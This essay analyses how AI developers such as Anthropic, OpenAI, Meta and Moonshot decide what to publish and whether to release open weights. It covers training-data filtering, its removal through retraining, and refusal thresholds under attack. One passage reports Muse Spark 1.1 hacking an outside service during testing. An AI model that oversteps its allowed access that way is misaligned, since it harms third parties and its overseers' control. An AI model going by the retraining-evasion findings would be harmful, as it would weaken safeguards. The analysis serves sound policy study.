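In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced about 150 more partners, bringing the total to roughly 200. Anthropic estimated in the same post that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, so at most about one in a thousand of them had the model. Later the company offered $35 million in credits to groups that help open-source maintainers, including with patching, according to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*. The credits addressed the bottleneck, since a head start helps only to the extent that defenders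 can fix flaws before it ends.

Anthropic wrote on 2 June that rivals would have similar models within 6 to 12 months, and that it had not yet developed the safeguards a general release would need. A week later, it judged its new safeguards good enough and released Fable 5 to the public. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. A developer planning a head start should therefore expect it to be short, partly because its own view of what is safe to sell may change quickly.

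### Removing dangerous knowledge before an open release

Retraining can remove an open-weight model's refusals, so some developers try to keep the model from ever learning dangerous material. O'Brien and colleagues tested this idea by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words).

Researchers used a list of keywords to flag training documents that might contain knowledge relevant to biological weapons. In the strictest version, they removed every flagged document, more than 8% of the total. In another version, a small classifier reviewed some of the flagged documents and put the harmless ones back. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

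O'Brien and colleagues tested the models' knowledge with biology questions that serve as a harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge. They first discarded questions that other models could answer from the options alone, because choosing the longest of the four answers scored 46%. The filtered models did no better than chance on a version of the test in which they could not compare the options. Their general knowledge did not noticeably suffer.

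Then they tried to put the knowledge back by retraining the models on 305 million tokens of the kind of text they had removed. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after training, usually fail within a few hundred steps of retraining. The filtered models substantially resisted it for 10,000 steps. Retraining on unrelated text did not bring the knowledge back, though it quickly undid one of the best earlier safeguards.

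This is a strong result against a casual attacker but weak evidence about a well-funded group, because the retraining took only about 17 hours on two chips and used roughly 1/1,800 as many tokens as the original training. The models were also tiny by current standards (Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many weights), and a larger model may be better at inferring missing facts from related ones.

Filtering also failed when the testers gave the model a passage containing the answer along with the question. An additional safeguard helped, but no combination of safeguards withstood both retraining and supplied text. O'Brien and colleagues point out that someone who can find the right passage could read it without the model, so the model may add little. This is less reassuring if the model can explain a difficult passage or plan the work it describes.

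Moonshot tried filtering on one of the strongest open-weight models. While it was training Kimi K3.1 Pro, it found that the model's hacking ability kept rising, and traced this to security material in the general training data and security tasks in later training. It removed both but kept ordinary coding, as Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, explains. The company then tested whether the model could turn recently disclosed software flaws into working attacks within three attempts. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, gives the scores:

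| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. Filtering probably did less here than in *Deep Ignorance* because hacking draws on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep, while the biology questions depended more on particular facts. Moonshot also started from Kimi K3, so it could not remove what that model had already learned. Since anyone can now train K3.1 Pro on security material, 90.5% is a reasonable guess at the score outsiders could restore.

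Moonshot said it wanted to avoid releasing weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). By its own test it succeeded, because DeepSeek's model already scored higher. The company also argues that open models help organisations inspect old, neglected software, but removing hacking skill presumably makes a model somewhat worse at this too.

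### Does partial closure mainly protect profits?

A company that withholds its methods while selling its models gains commercially, whether or not this makes anyone safer. Some of Google DeepMind's reported decisions fit a commercial motive better than a concern for safety, because the withheld results would not help anyone build a weapon. For example, researchers said the company had held back work in which Google's own models performed worse, according to Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage*.

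Project Glasswing is a harder case. Anthropic kept its strongest model from most customers for about two months and gave away a lot of computing time. But it also got good publicity and planned to charge participants once the free credits ran out.

A paper withheld for profit slows rivals as much as one withheld for safety. But profit is a poor guide to which papers to withhold, because it gives a developer a reason to hide embarrassing safety results and no reason to hide dangerous results that have no commercial value. The lead gained by withholding papers also makes people safer only if the developer uses it for safety work. Outsiders could judge this partly by whether the developer discloses more about its tests and failures as it publishes less about its methods.

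### Which steps can a developer reverse?

A developer can almost always become more open later. Becoming more closed again depends on what it has already let out.

| Step | What the developer can still change | What it can't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Delayed or selective publication | When, or whether, unpublished papers appear | Papers that people have read |
| Older or smaller open models | Whether to release the next one | Downloaded copies |
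| Structured access, including for defenders | Users, safeguards and the service itself | Saved outputs and models distilled from them |
| Filtered open weights | The training data for the next model | Downloaded copies and any retraining by others |

Hosted access is the easiest kind to withdraw, and sometimes a government orders its withdrawal. According to Anthropic, the US government ordered all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspended in 2026. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that a successor to Fable 5 was generally available by September.

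A developer closing in steps should stop releasing weights before it restricts its hosted service, and should start delaying papers on its most valuable methods while it still has recent methods to protect. It also has to move quickly, because four steps taken six months apart would take eighteen months, and some forecasters expect AI to be able to replace the best human AI researchers sooner than that.

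## What did OpenAI forecast, and what did it do?

OpenAI predicted in 2018 that it would publish less as AI became more dangerous, and it now publishes much less about how it builds its models. No other leading developer has such a long record of planning to publish less and then doing so. OpenAI's case also shows how hard it is to tell whether a developer publishes less because of danger or because of competition.

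### A private plan to become less open

In January 2016, a few weeks after OpenAI's launch, Ilya Sutskever emailed his co-founders Musk, Altman and Greg Brockman about Alexander's essay *Should AI Be Open?*. He accepted that publishing everything could help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware to build an unsafe AI. In the email, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2024), Sutskever thought it would make sense "to start being less open" as OpenAI got closer to building AI. He wrote that the "Open" in the name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, so it was "totally OK to not share the science". He added that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes".

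After Musk sued, OpenAI (2024) published the email along with his reply, "Yup". It left the remark about recruitment out of the main text of its post.

That remark gives OpenAI a second reason to stop sharing its work. A laboratory that shares its work to attract researchers can stop once it can attract them in other ways, such as high pay or the chance to work on the best models. This could happen long before AI becomes dangerous.

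### The forecast in the charter

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI said it published most of its AI research. It expected "safety and security concerns" to reduce its publishing in future, and to make it more important to share research on safety, policy and standards. It did not say when it would start publishing less or how capable AI would have to be by then, or mention competition as a possible reason.

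The clause was a forecast, but other parts of the charter were commitments. For example, OpenAI committed to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI first, and to help it instead. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed within two years.

### GPT-2 in four steps

OpenAI first acted on the forecast in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights that could write several coherent paragraphs. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI worried that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others or produce spam. It published a paper and a much smaller version of the model but withheld the full model, the training data and the training code. It quoted the charter's forecast to explain the decision, which it called an experiment,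 and admitted that some researchers could reproduce the model.

| Date in 2019 | Weights in the version released | Share of full size | What OpenAI knew by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Little about real use |
| May | 355 million | 23% | Many others could already train a model this capable |
| August | 774 million | 50% | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | Others had released larger models, and there was no strong evidence of misuse |

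OpenAI's partners studied the larger versions before the public had them. In August, OpenAI reported that Cornell researchers had found that 72% of one group of readers considered GPT-2's news articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. In November, it added that the full model scored 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, only slightly more than the 6.72 for the version half its size. The small difference made OpenAI more willing to release the full model. The Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could retrain GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI's detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, but the company thought the detector was too inaccurate to rely on alone.

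OpenAI saw people discussing GPT-2's potential for spam and phishing, but no cases of misuse. Since the half-size model was nearly as convincing and had been public for three months, the lack of misuse was reasonable evidence that the full model would do little harm. The delay probably protected people very little, because others could already build similar models.

OpenAI described the experiment in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019). According to MIT Technology Review, OpenAI concluded that both the staged release and the research partnerships were worth repeating. But it did not release the weights of its next language model.

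### GPT-3 as a service

GPT-3 was much more capable than GPT-2. OpenAI published a paper about the model but did not release its weights. Instead, in June 2020, it began offering access through an API, its first product. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for this. Selling access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. Few organisations could afford to run such a large model, so an API would reach more small businesses. OpenAI could also respond to misuse by withdrawing access.

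The second reason explains why OpenAI offered a service, but not why it withheld the weights, since it could have done both. The first and third reasons do explain it, but they are hard to separate because free copies would have both competed with the service and been impossible to control.

OpenAI did use its control. It began with a private test, reviewed each customer's application before launch, and said it would cut off people who used the model for harassment or spam. In a later submission to NTIA, OpenAI (2024) said it had worked with Microsoft to disrupt state-linked hackers who were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It could not have done this if the hackers had been running their own copies of the models. Microsoft also had a commercial interest in GPT-3, which it licensed for its own products in September 2020.

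OpenAI changed its stated purpose at about the same time. In earlier filings it said it wanted to help the world build safe AI technology, but in its 2021 filing it said it aimed to develop and deploy the technology itself, according to Willison's year-by-year comparison.

### GPT-4 and secrecy about methods

OpenAI had kept GPT-3's weights private but explained how it built the model. With GPT-4, in March 2023, it withheld most of the explanation too. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omits the model's size, the hardware, the amount of training compute, the make-up of the training data and the training method. OpenAI attributed these omissions to "both the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of such models. It did publish its testing software and an account of the model's risks. It also planned to give more technical details to third parties who could advise it on what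 to disclose.

Sutskever, by then chief scientist, gave a more specific reason for the secrecy. In an interview for *With GPT-4, OpenAI's chief scientist says the company has 'a recipe for producing magic'* (Kahn, 2023), he said it was primarily because "it is simply a competitive environment". He said safety would become an important reason later, when more capable models could easily do harm. He told *The Verge* that both reasons were "self evident", according to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Is Everything It Promised Not to Be*.

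*The Verge* also asked him why OpenAI had changed its approach to sharing research. "We were wrong. Flat out, we were wrong," he replied, as Fortune (2023) reported. He argued that open-sourcing AI made no sense if AGI was going to be extremely powerful. In a longer extract quoted by Downes, he predicted that this would be obvious to everyone within a few years. The following month, in Stanford eCorner's *Open-Source vs. Closed-Source AI* (2023), he said that the capability of current models was "not that high".

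These remarks are hard to reconcile with the 2016 email. In that email, Sutskever called early openness the right strategy and expected OpenAI to close later, so closing should not have required him to admit a mistake. His point about extremely powerful AGI is a good reason to close eventually, but it is a reason to close while models are still fairly weak only if what a developer publishes then will still help its rivals when AGI is near.

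### When did OpenAI first treat a model as dangerous?

OpenAI had no published system for rating dangerous capabilities when it released GPT-4. It later tested whether GPT-4 could help people create biological threats and found no significant marginal risk. In its March 2024 submission to NTIA, it wrote that "even our most capable current models are not rated as especially risky".

Fortune (2025) reported that ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for a user, was the first product OpenAI treated as High in biology. OpenAI said it was being cautious and had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It made the same decision about GPT-5, according to its report on that model.

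| Event | Date | Time before or after the first High rating |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI offers GPT-3 as a service and keeps its weights | June 2020 | 61 months before |
| OpenAI withholds GPT-4's training details | March 2023 | 28 months before |
| OpenAI tells NTIA that its models are not especially risky | March 2024 | 16 months before |
| OpenAI treats ChatGPT agent as High in biology | July 2025 | – |
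| OpenAI releases the weights of gpt-oss | August 2025 | 1 month after |

The 28-month gap makes it unlikely that OpenAI hid GPT-4's training details to prevent immediate misuse. In any case, a criminal who wanted to misuse GPT-4 needed access to the model, and would have gained little from knowing how many chips were used to train it.

But the gap does not rule out a concern about safety, because a developer worried about a close race has to start hiding its methods before the critical stage. If secrets have a half-life of one year, a method that OpenAI withheld in March 2023 had about a 20% chance of still being secret in July 2025 and about a 9% chance in August 2026, when OpenAI could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached the Critical level in hacking. Withholding the method was then justified if the harm of rivals having it would be more than five times the benefit of publishing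 it (for the earlier date) or eleven times (for the later one). A cautious developer could have believed this, so Sutskever's statement that competition was the main reason is better evidence of commercial motives than the dates are.

### Why did OpenAI return to open weights?

In early 2025 Altman said that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" on open source. According to Fortune (2025), he also admitted that DeepSeek, which had just released a strong open-weight model, had reduced OpenAI's lead. VentureBeat (2025) reports that in March he promised an open model, which OpenAI then postponed from July to August.

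OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes, with 117 billion and 21 billion weights. In *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025), OpenAI said that open models would help researchers and smaller organisations and let people run AI on their own machines. *Open weights and AI for all* (2025) adds a political reason. OpenAI wanted other countries to build on American AI, which it described as a form of soft power, and it cited the Trump administration's support for open-weight models.

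OpenAI also had a business reason to release an open model. Naveen Rao, a vice president at the software company Databricks, told *Fortune* that it would give OpenAI a presence among customers who didn't want to use ChatGPT or its API. OpenAI gave away relatively little. The larger gpt-oss model was about as good at reasoning as o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller closed models, and *OpenAI launches its first open model in years* (Goldman, 2025) notes that OpenAI kept its most valuable intellectual property secret.

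The release is compatible with caution, since OpenAI's worst-case tests had put gpt-oss below its High threshold. Passing those tests made the release acceptable to OpenAI, but it doesn't explain why the company wanted to release an open model in 2025 after keeping its language models closed for five years. Competition from open-weight models had become much stronger in that time, while AI had not become less dangerous.

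### What the 2026 principles keep and drop

On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published a new statement of its principles, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026). It has the same mission as the charter, to ensure that AGI benefits all of humanity, but differs from it on several of the points that matter for openness.

| Subject | 2018 charter | 2026 principles |
|---|---|---|
| Publishing research | Expects safety and security concerns to reduce it | No forecast or commitment |
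| Safety research | Commits to doing it and encouraging others to adopt it | Commits to continuing work on alignment, with no mention of sharing it |
| Another project close to AGI | Commits to stop competing and help, if the project is safety-conscious | Expects periods of collaboration with governments and other developers |
| Concentrated power | Commits to avoid uses of AI that unduly concentrate it | Resists it through wide access to AI and democratic decisions |

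Altman calls OpenAI's nervousness about releasing GPT-2 "a misplaced worry", but credits it with leading the company to iterative deployment, which means giving people successively more capable systems so that society can adapt to each one. Euronews (2026) also says access for everyone is central to the new approach. The Decoder points out that Altman wants many people to use AI but does not call for many competing providers, so OpenAI could remain a central provider and still say it was spreading power.

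This is close to what Sutskever meant by "Open" in 2016. Under iterative deployment, more people can use OpenAI's systems as they become more powerful, even though the company explains less about how it builds them. The new principles contain almost nothing about methods or weights, which are the subject of the open-then-close policy.

Altman promises to be transparent about when, how and why OpenAI's principles change. But he doesn't explain why the new statement omits the forecast about publishing and the pledge to help a rival. The forecast may have seemed out of date, since OpenAI had already stopped publishing most details of how it trains its leading models.

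### What the lawsuit showed

In his lawsuit, Musk accused Altman and OpenAI of breaking commitments to keep the laboratory a non-profit. The case also raised the question of what they had promised about openness. When the trial began in April 2026, OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt told jurors there was no record of a promise to Musk to open-source everything, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). The "Yup" email partly supports him, because it shows that Musk had accepted a plan to share less.

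The trial also drew attention to OpenAI's removal of a reference to open source from its corporate certificate in 2022. KTVU's *Live updates* paraphrased the defence as arguing in its closing that OpenAI avoided open source so as not to speed up competitors' progress. This reason does not settle OpenAI's motive, since a company can use a lead over its competitors for profit or for safety work.

On 18 May the jury found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge accepted its verdict. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* explains that the case ended before jurors could consider whether the founders had broken their promises. The jury therefore did not decide whether OpenAI owed anyone openness. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, Fortune (2026) reported.

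### Did OpenAI share more safety research?

The second half of the charter's forecast is harder to check, because OpenAI predicted that sharing safety research would become more important, not that it would share more. It does now publish kinds of safety documents that it did not publish in 2018, including reports on the risks of new models and its framework for deciding which capabilities need safeguards. When it released gpt-oss, it published its method for testing what a malicious user could do with the model and offered $500,000 in prizes to people who found new safety problems.

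Some of these disclosures are useful in the way advocates of outside oversight want. For example, OpenAI said it had not directly trained the gpt-oss models' chains of thought. By contrast, its report on GPT-5 describes the training data only in general terms.

OpenAI has released many more products, and a risk report on each one would increase the number of safety documents even if its researchers shared less of what they learned. A higher count therefore doesn't necessarily mean that safety makes up a larger part of the company's work. A better test would compare the number of substantial safety papers each year with the number of researchers, and check how many of them explain a method well enough for others to use it. The available examples support only the conclusion that OpenAI has kept publishing safety work while becoming much more secretive about training.

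### Was the motive safety or commerce?

A developer interested only in profit would often have made the same choices as one interested only in safety. For instance, both would have offered GPT-3 as a service. Decisions where the two would have differed are better evidence of what OpenAI wanted.

| Decision | Purely commercial developer | Purely cautious developer | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Releases it at once for publicity, or keeps it to sell | Withholds it until tests and monitoring are reassuring | Withheld it, monitored smaller versions, then gave it away |
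| GPT-3 | Sells access and hides the method | Starts with vetted users, and releases the weights once stronger open models exist | Sold access to vetted users, published a paper and kept the weights |
| GPT-4 | Hides the training details from everyone | Publishes harmless details and shows sensitive ones to auditors | Hid nearly all training details but planned to show more to some third parties |
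| gpt-oss | Releases a model that won't replace its best products | Releases a model only if worst-case tests show little added risk | Released a weaker model after worst-case tests |

OpenAI's decision to withhold GPT-2 is the best evidence that it acted out of caution. It had no product to protect at the time, and it released the full model for free eight months after announcing a profit-making arm in March 2019 (the date given in OpenAI's account of its dispute with Musk).

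GPT-4 is the best evidence of commercial motives. A purely cautious developer would have had little reason to hide every training detail, and would have explained which ones were dangerous. It would also have used the lead it gained from secrecy to work on safety. According to Kahn, OpenAI spent about six months after the main training run making GPT-4 safer and easier to use. But it then sold a product whose success showed every competitor that the approach was worth copying. Secrecy could slow those competitors, but the product gave them a reason to spend more on working out the training details.

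OpenAI therefore seems to have become more closed between 2020 and 2023 mostly for commercial reasons, with safety as a real additional reason for keeping the weights private. The safety case for secrecy has become much stronger since then, because OpenAI now has models that it rates High and Critical. OpenAI could be right to keep its methods secret today even if it originally did so for profit.

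OpenAI's record is weak evidence that a developer will stop sharing its work openly when AI becomes dangerous, because doing so also helped OpenAI make money. Its forecast and its business interests never conflicted. A company that profits from giving its models away would have a financial reason to keep sharing them.

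## What has Meta promised about open weights, and what has it done?

In 2024 Meta had a financial reason to keep sharing its Llama models, because it earned its money from advertising and lost few sales by giving them away. Even then, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reserved the right to stop. Meta later kept its best model closed but promised to release the weights of an updated version, which it then did.

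| When | What Meta or Zuckerberg said | What Meta did next |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Meta is inclined to keep opening its models, unless one becomes too dangerous | Released the weights of Llama 3.1 in July 2024 |
| February 2025 | Meta will not release a high-risk model until safeguards have reduced the risk | Released the weights of Llama 4 in April 2025 |
| July 2025 | Superintelligence will require care about what to open | Kept Muse Spark closed in April 2026 |
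| April 2026 | Meta hopes to open later versions | Released the weights of a small model, Muse Glimmer, in August |
| August 2026 | Meta will open Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks | Opened it in October |
| August 2026 | Meta's board will approve release criteria and review each release | Announced the October release without mentioning the board |

### The case for open source in 2024

Zuckerberg published an essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, when Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024. He argued that if everyone had similar models, governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to hold back smaller bad actors. He also argued that releasing models would not undercut Meta's revenue, because Meta did not sell access to them, and that competition was so close that opening any one model would give rivals little advantage.

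Meta's openness also depended on the business reasons he gave, although he did not present them as conditions. If Meta started selling access to its models or got well ahead of its competitors, it would have more to lose from openness.

In April 2024 Mark Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that Meta had not committed to releasing everything it built. He said Meta would withhold a model if there were a qualitative change in what it could do and releasing it seemed irresponsible. He did not specify what kind of change he meant.

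### The first framework and the 2025 letter

Meta turned this condition into rules in February 2025 with its Frontier AI Framework, which it called a first iteration. The framework covered hacking and chemical and biological weapons. It sorted models into three risk levels, with the instructions "Release", "Do not release" and "Stop".

On 30 July 2025 Zuckerberg published a letter on "personal superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that helps individuals pursue their own goals. He wrote that Meta had begun to see its AI systems slowly improve themselves (The Decoder). He also expected superintelligence to raise new safety concerns, and said Meta would therefore have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025).

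Bellan (2025), in *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*, read the letter as a change in release policy. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company's position had not changed and that it would keep training both open and closed models. On an earnings call the same day, Zuckerberg repeated the safety concerns and added that some models were becoming so large that few other people could use them, and that sharing these might mainly help competitors.

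Meta's competitive position had also worsened by then. Less than three weeks before the letter, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Zhou (2025) wrote in *Meta Superintelligence* that Meta was falling behind the leading laboratories and had lost its lead in open-weight models to DeepSeek.

### The 2026 rules

Meta replaced its framework with the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* on 7 April 2026, the day before it released Muse Spark. The new framework adds a third area of risk, loss of control, in which people permanently lose the ability to direct, change, contain or shut down an AI system. Meta said the same standards would apply to open releases, API access and closed products.

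Testers usually start with a version of the model that has no safeguards, so that Meta can learn what the model could do without them. For hacking, they begin with simple exercises. If the model solves at least 75% of any category of exercises within ten attempts, Meta provisionally treats it as high-risk and won't deploy it until it has taken harder tests. In one of these, the model must break into a company-sized network without setting off any alarms.

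Two executives, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, then assign the model a level.

| Level before safeguards | What puts a model there | What Meta requires | Instruction in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate or lower | It could not substantially contribute to any of Meta's catastrophic scenarios | Meta may deploy it | "Release" |
| High | Deploying it could substantially contribute to one | Meta may deploy it only if safeguards reduce the risk to moderate or lower | "Do not release" |
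| Critical | Developing it further could substantially contribute to one, or deploying it could uniquely enable one and safeguards could not prevent this | Meta may continue development only if catastrophic risks stay within acceptable levels, and may deploy it only on the same terms as a high-risk model | "Stop" |

The new version of Meta's framework makes it easier for a model to count as dangerous, because a substantial contribution to a catastrophe is now enough, whereas the main test in 2025 was whether the model would "uniquely enable" one. But Meta also removed the instruction to stop. The change at the high-risk level is smaller than the labels suggest, because the 2025 framework already allowed release once safeguards had reduced the risk to moderate.

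In its hacking scenarios, Meta compares a model with what attackers could do without any frontier AI, so successive releases cannot gradually raise the baseline. Its security commitment at the critical risk level is weaker, because Meta promises to protect the weights only as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable".

Once the safeguards are in place, either executive can approve deployment. The Chief AI Officer, Alexandr Wang, joined Meta to make its AI more competitive, so he has to judge the safety of releases he has strong reasons to want.

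### A closed Muse Spark

Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April 2026 without downloadable weights. It was the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, a unit that Meta had spent billions of dollars to staff and equip. Fortune (2026) reported that on Meta's own benchmarks the model competed with the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google across many tasks. Llama 4 had been a flop, so Meta now seemed to be competitive again.

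Meta was also giving some customers a private preview of an API, which *Life After Llama* interprets as a move to compete with OpenAI, Google and Anthropic for business customers. If so, Meta would soon lose one of the reasons Zuckerberg gave for openness in 2024, that it did not sell access to its models.

Many developers who had built on Llama were disappointed. The software engineer Addy Osmani was too, but he thought Meta's decision was understandable given competitive, safety and regulatory pressures. He noted that Meta hoped to open later versions.

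Meta had a possible safety reason for keeping the model closed. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published on 28 April, rated the model high-risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards, and moderate or lower afterwards. "High" meant that Meta could not rule out a substantial contribution to one of its scenarios. The safeguards included refusals, detection of persistent misuse, and monitoring of what users did over time. An open release would have made the refusals easy to remove and the monitoring impossible, so it would have had trouble meeting Meta's standard.

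But the tests in the report cannot be why Meta ruled out an open release. The testers assumed that users would not have the weights, so they did not retrain the model as an attacker might. Meta said it would publish further reports if it released the model in a substantially different way.

### Zuckerberg's case against concentrated control

Zuckerberg defended openness again on 10 August 2026 in Meta's essay *The Future is for Everyone*. He argues that no single superintelligence could be good for everyone, however well it was trained, because people want conflicting things. He concludes that safety has to come from a balance of power in which many people have their own AI. For example, he says that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, trials would be fairer than they are now.

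He concludes that the most dangerous course would be for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them to themselves. Supporters of the open-then-close policy want developers to do something similar, at least with the weights.

The lawyer example works because both sides are in the same court and can answer each other. Hacking is similar in some ways, since defenders can use AI to find and fix flaws, and Zuckerberg expects them to have more computing power than attackers. Biological weapons are different, because people cannot defend themselves against a virus just by having the model that helped design it. Zuckerberg proposes tighter control of dangerous materials and faster approval of new medicines, and would change the strategy if harmful examples began to appear. Waiting for examples might be acceptable for a service that Meta can alter, but it is not acceptable for open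 weights, because Meta cannot change the copies people have already downloaded.

His argument also supports wide use of AI more than it supports open weights. Much of the essay is about personal agents that Meta would offer free to billions of people. If most people could reach superintelligence only through Meta, the company would still decide which models they got and on what terms. He promises less on weights, writing only that Meta will "resume releasing some open source models soon".

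Reporters linked the essay to Meta's difficulties. Chan (2026) noted in *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* that Meta had struggled to keep up with rivals with closed models. Fortune (2026) suggested that Meta might be trying to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of those from OpenAI and Anthropic. These motives help explain why Zuckerberg made the argument in August and not in April, though they don't make the argument wrong.

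### The board's new role

In the same essay, Zuckerberg wrote that neither he nor anyone else should decide alone how to deploy superintelligence. He announced that Meta's independent board of directors would approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release met them. This could be an improvement on the April framework, in which the two executives made the release decisions and the board had only general oversight.

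The board's review is a limited check, though, because the reviewers are Meta's own directors, who also have to consider its profits, and not a separate safety body. Zuckerberg acknowledges that he controls Meta, and a founder with most of the votes can replace directors who refuse him. He also did not say whether the board could block a release that failed its review. He encouraged other companies to adopt similar structures, pointing out that their chief executives also have extensive authority over releases.

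### From Muse Glimmer to Muse Spark Open

On the day of the essay, Meta released Muse Glimmer under a permissive licence. It has 30 billion weights, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026), and can run on a personal computer. Meta distilled it from the closed Muse Spark. Meta also promised to open the weights of the much stronger Muse Spark 1.2 "in the next few weeks", according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

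In September Meta released Muse Spark 1.3, its most capable model so far. The Next Web's *Meta’s new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that Meta had not decided whether to open version 1.3 but still planned to open version 1.2.

Meta released the weights on 15 October, about nine weeks after promising to. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that the model is Muse Spark 1.2, which Meta gave extra safety training and renamed Muse Spark Open. It has 816 billion weights and can run on two Apple desktop computers with about a terabyte of memory between them. A user therefore doesn't need a data centre or a hosting company, either of which might notice misuse.

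The licence for Muse Spark Open protects Meta's business more than it protects the public. Developers can adapt the model and build it into their own software for free (Riley, 2026, *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work*). A company that sells the model as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once its revenue passes $20 million over twelve months. The licence also forbids military and critical-infrastructure uses, but a criminal with a copy of the weights can ignore these bans.

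The timing also suited Meta. Zuckerberg had written in August that even a two-month advantage over other developers was "incredibly valuable". Meta released the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 about two months after the model first came out, when the company already had a newer one.

### Was it safe to open?

Under the April framework, Meta has to update its risk report and run tougher tests when it moves a model from a closed to an open release. It has to consider attackers who can retrain the model, and to train the model further in dangerous subjects itself, much as OpenAI did with gpt-oss.

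By October Meta was using a successor, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework. Meta stated in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that the model met the new framework's thresholds for release and had strong safeguards in the areas the company measured. It put detailed results in the model card, a document that accompanies the weights, and promised a full evaluation report later.

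Meta does not explain in the announcement how it solved the problem it had in April. The first Muse Spark was rated high-risk in biology and chemistry before safeguards, and version 1.2 is presumably at least as capable. Muse Spark Open may resist retraining unusually well, tests of the retrained model may have been more reassuring than the April rating, or the new thresholds may be more permissive.

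Even the April framework did not require models to refuse harmful requests very reliably. As an example of what it would accept from a model above the moderate level, Meta cited safe responses to at least 80% of requests on a test about biological weapons, and to at least 40% under a typical set of attacks. A model could meet that standard while giving unsafe responses to up to 60% of requests under attack. Meta said it might require more for more capable models or riskier types of release.

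The Future of Life Institute had already given Meta a D in the summer 2025 edition of its AI Safety Index, which grades companies on their safety practices. It recommended that Meta invest much more in technical safety research, especially in tamper-resistant safeguards for open-weight models. More safety training would address this concern only if its effects lasted after an attacker retrained the model.

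Two other incidents are reasons to want the full evaluation. According to The Next Web, Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an outside service during testing, after a vendor left test environments online with their safeguards disabled. Fortune reports that Meta once published benchmark results that made an earlier model look more capable than the version most people could use. These incidents don't show that the October assessment was wrong, but they make Meta's summary of it less persuasive.

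Zuckerberg answers critics of open models by arguing that restricting them would leave ordinary systems less secure and concentrate power. In the August essay he pointed to Hugging Face's use of open models during its breach. He also thinks biological risk calls for humility, because people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and this has rarely become a significant problem. That record is somewhat reassuring, but most of it predates AI that could capably help such people.

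Meta could also argue that the release added little risk. In April it tested Muse Spark on practical obstacles to making chemical weapons, making biological weapons and carrying out an attack. Meta reported scores of 66.7, 50 and 92, while an unnamed open model scored 53.3, 56.3 and 92. By October the competition was stronger. Riley reports that Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8 all beat Muse Spark Open on a coding test, although it did better than all three at choosing and using software tools. These scores make it less likely that the release added much risk, but they do not show that the model is safe.

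### Has Meta said that superintelligence will stay closed?

Zuckerberg did not promise this in the July 2025 letter or the August 2026 essay, and neither the April 2026 framework nor the October announcement of Muse Spark Open contains such a rule. The letter comes closest, because in it Zuckerberg said Meta would be careful about what it opened, but Meta could do that and still open almost anything. The Decoder interpreted the letter to mean that Meta no longer seemed to plan to release its most advanced AI to the public, but the August 2026 essay suggests otherwise.

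Under the April framework, Meta could release the weights of a superintelligent model if it judged the remaining risk to be moderate or lower, because the risk levels depend on particular catastrophes and not on superintelligence itself. Meta would probably find this very hard to show, since such a model would be likely to help cause at least one of those catastrophes and people could remove its safeguards. The framework might therefore keep superintelligence closed in practice, but only as long as Meta kept the rule and applied it strictly.

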